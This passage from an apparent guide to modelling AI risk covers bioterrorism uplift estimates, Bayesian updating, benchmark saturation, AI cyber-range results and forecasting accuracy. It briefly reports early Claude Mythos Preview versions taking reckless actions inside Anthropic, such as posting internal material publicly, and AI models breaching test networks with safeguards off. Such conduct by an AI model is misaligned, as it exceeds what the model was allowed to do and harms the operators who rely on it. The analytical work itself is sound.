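*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk that one person or a very small group deliberately starts an epidemic, for which there is even less experience to draw on. Like the worm report, it begins with hypothetical test results. In the imagined randomized trial, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, and an expert panel finds that AI can also help with planning an attack.

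The model has six inputs: how many people have each level of training, what share could do the laboratory work, what share would be stopped, how many would try in a given year, how likely an attempt is to start an epidemic, and how many people would die. The ranges are 90% intervals.

| | Without the AI capability | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People able to carry out such an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
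| Chance of an epidemic from such an attack, per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of capable people rises 11-fold but the risk only 7-fold, because most of the newly capable people aren't trained biologists, and Righetti assumes that people without that training are less likely to try.

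The weakest input is the number of people who would try. Righetti puts it between about one in 100 million and one in 3 million capable people per year, depending on their training. Nobody can observe rates that low directly, so Righetti based the estimates on past cases of bioterrorism and comparisons with other kinds of event. If all the rates were ten times higher, the risk would also be about ten times higher, and the historical record could hardly rule that out. Even if the annual risk had been 1.5% instead of 0.15% for the past 20 years, there would have been a 74% chance of no such epidemic.

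The table's figure of 14,000 expected deaths with the AI capability is the median, not the mean. There is a 5% chance that the expected number is above 305,000, and those cases alone contribute at least 0.05 × 305,000, or 15,250, to the mean. A lognormal distribution with a median of 14,000 and about the same spread has a mean of nearly 60,000. The same calculation for the case without AI gives a mean of about 8,000.

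Righetti values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion, which just reaches the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's framework. Using the means instead gives about 50,000 additional deaths, worth around $400 billion at the same value per life. As with Froolow's survey, someone deciding how much to spend on prevention should use the mean, although it depends heavily on the most extreme and least certain part of the distribution.

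Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were similar but somewhat lower, with the annual chance of an epidemic rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. This agreement is fairly weak evidence because they could see Righetti's analysis when they made their estimates.

A larger survey, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about the total risk. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% when they assumed AI had several hypothetical capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That is a factor of 5, compared with Righetti's 7. The survey's question covers more than lone attackers and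 assumes different AI capabilities, so the two results are compatible but don't really confirm each other.

In 2026 SaferAI began applying its own method to biological and other mass-casualty weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) explains that this will be harder than the cyber work because biosecurity experts must reason about attacks that have never taken place. They have no record comparable to the decades of breach reports and vulnerability databases that cybersecurity experts can use to check their judgments. The paper recommends panels that include specialists in biological weapons and biodefense as well as people who can interpret the AI tests. It also calls calibration training especially important for this work, although the intelligence analysts' results give little reason to expect that training to improve judgments of very small probabilities.

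## Revising the model as evidence arrives

SaferAI's cyber models describe the AI of late 2025, and some of their inputs went out of date within months. The same will happen to any AI risk model, so the modeler needs a rule for how much to change an interval when new evidence arrives.

The standard rule is Bayesian updating. Suppose a bank is about to introduce a new identity check. (The bank's figures are fictitious throughout.) Before any testing, an analyst thinks that callers with AI will defeat it about 10% of the time, and expresses this as a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9, which has a 90% interval from 0.6% to 28%. Bank staff then make 40 test calls with AI, and one succeeds. For each possible success rate, the analyst works out how probable that result would be:

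| Success rate | Chance of exactly one success in 40 calls |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | 36% |
| 10% | 6.6% |
| 25% | 0.01% |

The new distribution comes from multiplying each rate's original plausibility by this chance, then rescaling so the total is 100%. A 2% rate becomes 5.5 times as plausible relative to a 10% rate as it was before, and a 25% rate is left with almost no probability.

With a beta distribution, the analyst can add the successes to the first parameter and the failures to the second instead of multiplying. The new parameters are 2 and 48, which give a mean of 4% and a 90% interval from 0.7% to 9.3%. For other distributions, a program can draw many values from the old distribution and weight each one by the probability of the evidence if that value were true.

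The original belief has the same weight as 10 calls, because its parameters add up to 10. If the analyst had started with parameters of 10 and 90, the mean would also have been 10%, but the same test would have lowered it only to 7.9%. The analyst should therefore set the strength of the original belief before seeing any results.

### Tests that only partly resemble the real world

The analyst probably learns less from 40 calls made by bank staff than from 40 made by real criminals. A simple correction is to count each staff call as a quarter of a call. The test then adds 0.25 successes and 9.75 failures, which gives a mean of 6.25% and a 90% interval from 0.6% to 17%. Nobody can measure the right weight, so it's worth showing the result for several weights.

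Giving a test's results less weight doesn't correct for an error in a known direction, because it only moves the estimate back toward whatever the analyst believed before. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, uses "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks for an AI to attack. AISI has noted that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts. An AI should therefore succeed more often on them than against a well-defended company.

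It's better to estimate how success in the test relates to success in a real attack. In the earlier example of a bank's voice check, security staff with good recordings passed in 14 of 20 calls, odds of 14 to 6. Suppose the analyst thinks that criminals, with worse recordings, have between 0.1 and 0.8 times those odds. Combining that range with the sampling error in 20 calls gives criminals a median chance of passing of 40%, with a 90% interval from about 15% to 71%. That's almost the same as the interval the analyst chose by judgment, but critics can now see which assumption to dispute.

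This method also limits how much extra testing can narrow the interval. If staff made 2,000 calls instead of 20 and passed in 70% of them, the interval would still run from 19% to 65%, because more staff calls can't show how staff differ from criminals. With quarter weights, the interval would keep shrinking toward 70% as staff made more calls.

### What zero events show

Often the only evidence is that nothing has happened. If each of *n* independent trials has probability *p* of a success, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately:

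upper bound on *p* = 3/*n*, with 95% confidence

If 300 attempts produce no successes, the classical upper confidence bound on the success rate is about 1%. This bound is not a statement of belief about the rate. Showing that attackers get past a safeguard less than once in 10,000 attempts would take 30,000 attempts without a success.

The same rule applies when counting years. Twenty years without a deliberate epidemic started by a small group would put an upper limit of about 15% a year on the rate of such epidemics, which is 100 times Righetti's estimate of the rate without AI.

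The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If one tester makes 300 attempts using only three basic ideas, the evidence is closer to three trials than to 300, and the rule's upper bound for three trials is 3/3, or 100%, which rules out nothing. Criminals also differ from testers in that when one finds a method that works, others copy it, so the success rate can rise from almost zero to almost 100% in a week.

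Above all, the rule assumes a constant rate. Suppose instead that attacks become twice as frequent every year, and call next year's rate *r*. The expected number of attacks in all past years combined is then:

*r*/2 + *r*/4 + *r*/8 + … = *r*

If the rate of attacks doubles every year, the whole historical record, however long, contains only as much evidence as one year at next year's rate. With 95% confidence, a century without an attack would limit a constant rate to 0.03 a year, but it would limit next year's doubled rate only to 3 a year.

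A new AI system can break the pattern more abruptly than that. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the institute's hardest range so far, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. The older model's failures, however many, could not have put a bound on how well the newer models would perform.

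### Choosing what to measure

Evidence costs money, so a modeler has to choose which input to study. In the sensitivity analysis of the short fraud model, narrowing the range for the success rate to 0.32%–3.2% roughly halved the mean annual loss. But the 90% interval shrank only from $185,000–$540 million to about $316,000–$316 million, because the other two inputs were as uncertain as before. Judged by the interval alone, the study might seem like a waste.

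New evidence is valuable only if it could change a decision. Suppose a bank's mean loss from fraud is $189 million, and it can pay $60 million for a better check that would halve the fraud's success rate. The check would save about $95 million on average. On current evidence, the bank should buy it, for an expected gain of $35 million.

Suppose the bank could find out the exact success rate before deciding whether to buy the check. The check is worth buying only if the rate is above about 1.7%. The model gives a 65% probability that the rate is lower, in which case the bank would cancel the purchase. Knowing the rate would raise the bank's expected gain by about $24 million, to about $59 million, so the information is worth about $24 million. If the check cost $1 million instead of $60 million, the bank would buy it at almost any success rate, and knowing the rate would be worth less than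 $2,000.

These figures are upper limits, since a real study would narrow the range but not eliminate it. In this model, knowing the number of attempts would be worth exactly as much as knowing the success rate, because both ranges span a factor of 100. The bank may already have a good count of attempts in its call logs, so it should look there first.

Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models to find the largest sources of uncertainty and testing AI systems where more evidence would matter most. The largest uncertainties aren't always the ones where more evidence would matter most. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running a test where uncertainty is high and stops once the estimate is precise or stable enough. That saves computing time, but a modeler might stop even sooner, once no plausible result would change what anyone does.

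### When an interval should get wider

Evidence narrows a Bayesian's distribution on average, but a particular result can widen it a lot. The interval for the new identity check, for example, runs from 0.7% to 9.3%. Then a new voice model comes out, and staff using it succeed in three of their first five calls. If the analyst just adds these calls to the old ones, the mean rises to 9% and the interval becomes 4% to 16%, which seems far too low for a method that has just worked three times out of five.

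The mistake is to assume that the old calls and the new ones have the same success rate. Suppose the analyst had kept a 5% probability that a new voice model would make the old results irrelevant, in which case all success rates would be equally likely. Three successes in five calls are about 110 times more probable if the old results are irrelevant than under the old distribution. The probability that they are irrelevant therefore rises from 5% to 86%, and the 90% interval for the success rate becomes 7% to 84%. The analyst is right to be much less certain after the five calls than before them.

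AISI revised its estimate of how quickly AI hacking ability is growing. It measures this ability by the length of hacking task, in hours of expert work, that an AI can complete with 80% reliability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months. These rates imply growth in a year by factors of 2.8 and almost 6, respectively. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

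Before Mythos Preview, AISI had checked how much its estimate of the doubling time depended on any one AI model. Leaving out each model in turn moved the estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The check was sensible, but it covered only errors from a single unusual data point and couldn't allow for a change in the trend itself. A risk model that used 4.1 to 5.0 months as its 90% interval would therefore have been badly overconfident.

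An interval should also widen when something happens that wasn't in the risk model. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the AI's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that early versions had taken reckless actions inside the company, such as posting internal material publicly. Anthropic hadn't known how serious the risk was when it first gave staff those versions. Its automated audits had trouble imitating long sessions on networked computers, where the problem arose.

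When an incident arises from a scenario the model left out, other scenarios are probably missing too, so adding that one is not enough. Suppose a modeler expected 5% of incidents to come from scenarios outside the model, using a beta(1, 19) distribution. If three of the next ten incidents come from such scenarios, the estimate should rise to 4/30, or about 13%. The higher estimate should remain even after the modeler adds those three scenarios, unless there is some reason to think the new list is more complete than the old one.

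Greater uncertainty can raise a risk estimate by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents involving its models' behavior in cybersecurity tests. The change makes sense because, as in the example of the one-time catastrophe, a small chance that the risk is large can dominate the overall probability.

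### When a benchmark stops measuring

A risk indicator can also stop working, usually because AI systems reach its maximum score. Cybench, one of the two benchmarks on which SaferAI based its estimates, is a clear case. SaferAI took about 55% as the best score of late 2025. Anthropic's own tests, on 35 of the 40 puzzles, gave these results:

| AI model | Cybench score |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% |
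| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.5 also dates from late 2025, so the gap between 55% and 89% probably reflects different test conditions more than progress. Anthropic had also found that its graders had marked some successful answers as wrong, which changed some of its earlier scores. A risk model that uses a benchmark score therefore depends on who ran the test and how.

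Mythos Preview solved each of the 35 Cybench puzzles in all ten of its attempts. Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the best models, and the cyber tests in its September system card don't include it. By the rule of three, no failures in 350 attempts would put the failure rate below 1%, but ten attempts at one puzzle provide less evidence about other puzzles than one attempt at each of ten puzzles. Counting each puzzle once raises the bound to about 9%, and that bound applies only to puzzles of the same kind.

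Once an AI system gets a perfect score on Cybench, the Cybench input to SaferAI's models can't rise any further. Two systems with perfect scores get the same estimate from that input, even if one is far more dangerous. A perfect score shows only that a system's ability is at least as high as the test can measure.

Bayesian updating can use a test result even when the AI succeeds at every task. The longest task in AISI's test suite takes an expert 12 hours. Suppose an analyst's 90% interval for the longest task an AI can do reliably is 1 to 100 hours, with a lognormal distribution, and the AI then succeeds at everything in the suite. If the analyst treats this as proof that the limit is above 12 hours, the new interval is about 13 to 166 hours. The lower end rose because of the test, and the upper end rose by an amount that depends entirely on the shape of the distribution the analyst chose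 beforehand.

AISI's longer time estimates rest on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newest models solved nearly all of them, so the estimates have very large upper error bars. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text an AI reads and writes), which keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time estimate.

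A saturated test can also be hard to interpret when the score looks alarming. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards on running an online influence campaign, and it scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both are fair criticisms, but the result still makes low ability less likely, so the lower end of the estimated range of ability should rise.

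When a test becomes saturated, testers usually introduce a harder one. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software flaws, but only 39% on a version that uses flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The new version may be harder, or the training data may have included information about the older flaws. In either case, a modeler can't simply replace the old score with 39%. Experts have to estimate again what the new score means for real attacks, or somebody has to run both tests on several older AI models to see how the scores correspond.

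Testing skills separately can show which of a risk model's inputs have changed, while an overall score can hide this. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The average success rate at finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85% to 100%, but the rate for evasion hardly changed, at 52% against 51%. If a risk model has separate steps for breaking in and avoiding detection, this is a reason to raise the estimated probability of success at the first step and leave the second unchanged.

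AISI spent five months building its newest test, Zero Energy, with a security firm, and deliberately planted no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra got through it in five hours, though AISI's chief executive had expected it to hold for much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

| AI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
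| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Although the share of runs solved can't distinguish the two Astra models, time and cost both fell by more than 60% between them. This matters for a risk model because cheaper attacks let each criminal make more attempts.

There are good reasons not to enter 100% as the success rate against real companies. AISI turned off the models' safeguards, no defenders were responding, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems but didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. For hardened networks, the results seem to justify a much higher upper end, a somewhat higher best guess, and little change to the lower end until someone tests these models against active defenders.

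### Why estimates shouldn't drift predictably

If an analyst expects next month's evidence to raise an estimate, they should raise it now. Suppose an analyst estimates the probability of some event at 30%, and a coming test will either raise the estimate to 60% or lower it to 15%. The 30% is consistent only if the chance of the test raising it is one in three, because 1/3 × 60% + 2/3 × 15% = 30%. If the analyst thinks the two results are equally likely, the estimate should already be 37.5%.

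An estimate can be more likely to fall than to rise even when its expected change is zero. Suppose there's a 12% chance of a destructive computer worm this year, with the risk constant over time. After six months without one, the chance for the rest of the year is 6.2%. The estimate falls to that level in about 94% of cases and rises to 100% in the other 6%, so the average is still 12%.

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin turned this into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (2021). For a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, they measure two things:

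movement = the sum of the squared changes in *p*

uncertainty = *p* × (1 − *p*)

A Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Suppose a probability estimate changes from *p* to *q*. Movement is (*q* − *p*)², and uncertainty falls from *p* − *p*² to *q* − *q*². Because the average of *q* is *p*, the movement and the fall in uncertainty both have an average equal to the average of *q*² minus *p*².

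Suppose a forecaster's estimates go from 30% to 60%, 35%, 65% and 40%, and then the event doesn't happen. The movement is 0.09 + 0.0625 + 0.09 + 0.0625 + 0.16, or 0.465. Uncertainty fell from 0.21 to zero, so the movement was more than twice what we'd expect on average. One question is weak evidence, but if the movement is too large across many questions, the forecaster is probably overreacting to news. If it's too small, they are probably reacting too slowly or started out too confident.

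The test is nearly useless for catastrophes. An estimate that goes from 0.1% to 1% and back has a movement of only 0.00016, and the rare cases where disaster occurs account for almost all of the expected movement, so we would need thousands of such questions to learn anything. The test works better on intermediate questions, such as whether an AI will solve a given cyber range by March, especially where automated weekly forecasts supply many revisions.

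Shorter records are still worth checking for bias. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7, and then two models exceeded the new trend. If faster and slower were equally likely each time, two surprises in the same direction would happen half the time, so this is weak evidence of bias. Five in the same direction would happen only 1 time in 16, and a team that saw this should ask whether it keeps waiting for proof of something it already expects.

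### Keeping a record

A team can run these checks only if it has kept its old estimates and the reasons for them. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the evidence for each assumption and how confident the modelers are in it, so that the modelers can see which assumptions new information has undermined. They also think teams should hold reviews when the evidence changes, as well as on a regular schedule. Their examples of such changes are a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, a new test result and the failure of a core assumption.

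For the bank, part of such a record might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Review when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Callers with AI defeat the new check 0.7% to 9.3% of the time | 40 staff calls, 3 November 2026 | Medium | A new voice model comes out, or 3 of the month's 20 test calls succeed |
| Criminals make 1,000 to 100,000 attempts a year | Call logs, October 2026 | Low, since staff miss many attempts | Staff record more than 10,000 attempts in a month |
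| The rules for freezing transfers stay the same | Fraud team, October 2026 | High | The bank changes the rules |

Analysts can check a trigger by calculating how often it would go off at different success rates. Suppose it goes off when three or more of a month's 20 calls succeed. If the true success rate stays at 4%, this will happen in about 4% of months, or roughly once every two years. If the rate rises to 30%, the trigger has a 96% chance of going off in the first month. That seems like a good tradeoff when a false alarm leads only to a review. Some changes set off no trigger, so each assumption also needs an expiry date, perhaps six months away.

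Outside bodies sometimes prompt a revision. On the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for all organizations. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC advises that a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date. But the AISI report, the NCSC's warning and the news stories all concern the same test, so the modeler should count it only once.

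Entries about AI systems should give the exact version. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower, a range no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. The name "Mythos Preview" alone therefore doesn't identify which version AISI tested. Teams should also keep the original data in case a source later corrects its scores, as Anthropic did.

The risk model needs separate version numbers for new evidence and for changes in structure. Suppose version 1 of the fraud model gave a mean loss of $189 million, and version 2, with new ranges and a new structure, gives $120 million. If the team puts the new ranges into version 1 and gets $91 million, the evidence lowered the estimate by $98 million and the new structure raised it by $29 million. Without that comparison, readers might think the danger from fraud had fallen by $69 million and overlook the effect of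 the new structure.

Finally, a team should write down before a test how each possible result would change the estimate. Afterward, it's easy to find reasons why a success on an undefended network doesn't count, or why a failure was only bad luck. Those reasons may be correct, but they are more convincing if someone gave them in advance.

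## Scoring estimates and what the record shows

Once the outcomes are known, a team can count how many of its recorded intervals contained the true value. Of twenty 90% intervals, about 18 should. If the twenty outcomes are independent, a calibrated estimator gets 15 or fewer hits only about 4% of the time, so a score that low is fairly good evidence of overconfidence. The same estimator gets 16 or fewer hits 13% of the time, so a score of 16 could easily be bad luck.

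Passing this coverage test proves much less than failing it:

| How often the estimator's "90%" intervals really contain the truth | Chance of fifteen or fewer hits out of twenty |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 4% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 70% | 76% |
| 50% | 99% |

Someone who misses twice as often as they should (the 80% row) will usually pass.

Forecasts about AI are also rarely independent. If AI improves faster than expected, benchmark scores, company revenues and fraud losses may all end up above their intervals in the same year. Suppose each year has a 10% chance of a surprise like that, and half of an estimator's intervals miss when it happens, but only 5.6% miss in other years. The long-run miss rate is still 10%, so the estimator is calibrated. But the chance of fifteen or fewer hits out of twenty is 10%, compared with 4% if misses were independent, and the increase is almost entirely due to the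 one surprise. Adding another twenty questions about the same year wouldn't help much, so the estimator needs to be scored over more years.

### Scores for intervals

Counting hits ignores the width of the intervals. The estimator in the first section who answered nine questions with "between zero and a quadrillion dollars" would pass easily. The interval score penalizes width as well as misses. For a 90% interval it is:

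score = width + 20 × (distance from the outcome to the nearest end, if it falls outside)

The score is the interval's width plus 20 times the distance by which it misses the outcome, and lower scores are better. Suppose the outcome is 80. An interval from 20 to 60 has a width of 40 and misses by 20, so it scores 40 + 20 × 20, or 440. An interval from 10 to 100 contains the outcome, so it scores only its width, 90. If the outcome had been 50, the narrower interval would have scored better, with 40 against 90.

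With a multiplier of 20, estimators score best on average by reporting the interval they actually believe. Raising the top of an interval by one unit always adds one point to the penalty, and it removes 20 points if the outcome lies above the top. This lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance of a higher outcome is more than 1 in 20, so the best top is the estimator's real 95th percentile. The same argument puts the bottom at the 5th. For a 50% interval, the multiplier is 4.

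One problem is that errors on large quantities outweigh errors on small ones. A miss of $20 billion on national fraud losses counts a thousand times as much as a miss of $20 million on one bank's losses, even if both estimates were wrong by the same proportion. Taking logarithms of the estimates and outcomes before scoring fixes this. With logarithms to base 10, the interval from 20 to 60 scores 0.48 for width and 2.50 for the miss, for a total of 2.98, and the interval from 10 to 100 scores 1. These scores are the same whether the unit is dollars or billions of dollars.

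### Scores for probabilities

For a yes-or-no question, the log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A perfect score is 0. Giving that outcome 50% scores −0.69, giving it 1% scores −4.6, and giving it 0% scores minus infinity. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes that an event is 70% likely expects a score of −0.61 if they say 70%, but −0.76 if they say 90%.

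The Brier score is more common than the log score. It is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. It penalizes confident mistakes less than the log score does, which becomes a problem with very small probabilities.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, ran the largest test of forecasts about catastrophes, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and some about 2100.

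According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 (an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years) and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

FRI hoped that the experts and superforecasters would persuade each other, and paid for good arguments. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views. Some participants blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, then waiting so long for comments that they had forgotten the details. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

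The answers to 38 of the shorter-term questions are now known. Four of them concerned AI: the scores of language models on three benchmarks, and the year in which an AI would win a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes:

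| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average log score | −2.60 | −1.55 |

If the four questions are treated as independent, the experts gave the full set of results about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. But the rapid improvement in language models that followed decided all four. The experts did better on AI, but the evidence is closer to one good forecast than to four, and counting the results as a single surprise reduces the ratio to about 3.

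There's another reason not to make too much of the experts' better forecasts on AI. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50 and the real figure was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

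Individually, members of both groups failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. FRI explains that many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast but still didn't beat trend extrapolation. A modeler who puts a lot of work into a forecast should therefore always compare it with the trend line.

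### The expert panel and Todd's review

FRI's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) says the project aims to track what these groups believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, and why. Frequent questions that resolve early are useful for scoring forecasts, and the early outcomes have mostly differed from what the panel predicted.

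In the survey of late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure within a few weeks of the survey closing. The test had only 15 problems, so the 2026 forecast amounted to about two solved problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader also noted that earlier models had solved three different problems between them.

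The panel did only slightly better on METR's 80% time horizon. In April and May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who also forecasts for LEAP, went back over 18 months of predictions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Some of the comparisons are:

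| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| First AI solution to a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
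| Largest AI company's yearly revenue rate in September 2026 | $38 billion (the AI 2027 scenario) | About $65 billion |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's five formal forecasts show how hard it is to score a short record. Three fell within his intervals and two missed, both because AI progressed faster than he expected. A calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 8% of the time if those were 90% intervals, but three out of five is about what we should expect if they were 50% intervals. Two of the three hits are forecasts for the end of 2026, so in October he could say only that they seemed on track.

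He gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That seems reasonable, but he should have expressed the uncertainty with a wider interval. He also thought about benchmark scores on a linear scale, where going from 2% to 4% looks like a small step. On a logarithmic scale, it's as large as going from 10% to 20%.

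Forecasters have erred in both directions. In an earlier contest on Metaculus, a forecasting website, participants underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of relevant publications, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue may turn out too high, and he was right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment. A risk model needs forecasts of both AI's capabilities and its effects on the world. The record supports raising capability forecasts, but it gives much weaker grounds for raising forecasts of those effects.

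### AIRO

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) started asking AI models to estimate the probability of various catastrophes. Its public dashboard, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), collects forecasts from four leading models each week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources, and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The headline figure is the equally weighted median of the four forecasts.

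The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the figures for 10 September. The table shows them beside the median answers LEAP's experts gave to similar questions in May and June. As before, a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

| Event | AIRO | LEAP experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes a catastrophe within 12 months | 0.01% | |
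| AI causes a catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The AI models' estimates imply that the risk from AI is roughly 0.01% in the first year, then 0.14% a year until 2030, 0.29% a year from 2030 to 2050, and 0.14% a year after that. The estimated annual risk is therefore highest in the 2030s and 2040s.

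The models also forecast how fast AI will improve, using an index of benchmark results compiled by the research group Epoch AI. When progress was set at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, that model's risk estimate for 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4.

The four models on 10 September were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. Two come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, so they may well share mistakes. Their estimates for 2050 aren't especially close, ranging from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (Astra). Because the models search the web, they can find the published estimates of human experts. If AIRO's figures move toward LEAP's, the reason may simply be that the models found LEAP's reports.

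### How good AI forecasters are

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) bases its case for AIRO partly on how accurately AI systems forecast ordinary questions. FRI runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms.

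"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equally good", because a test with too few questions may not detect a real difference in accuracy. FRI warns that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, adds in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating normally make them more accurate.

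On market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, and an earlier system's answers correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested 527 forecasters on the site and found none that clearly beat the price, after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median didn't clearly beat it either. This suggests that the market questions mostly measure whether a forecaster can avoid making a good price worse. That matters for AIRO because forecasters have no good market price to copy when they estimate the risk of civilization ending.

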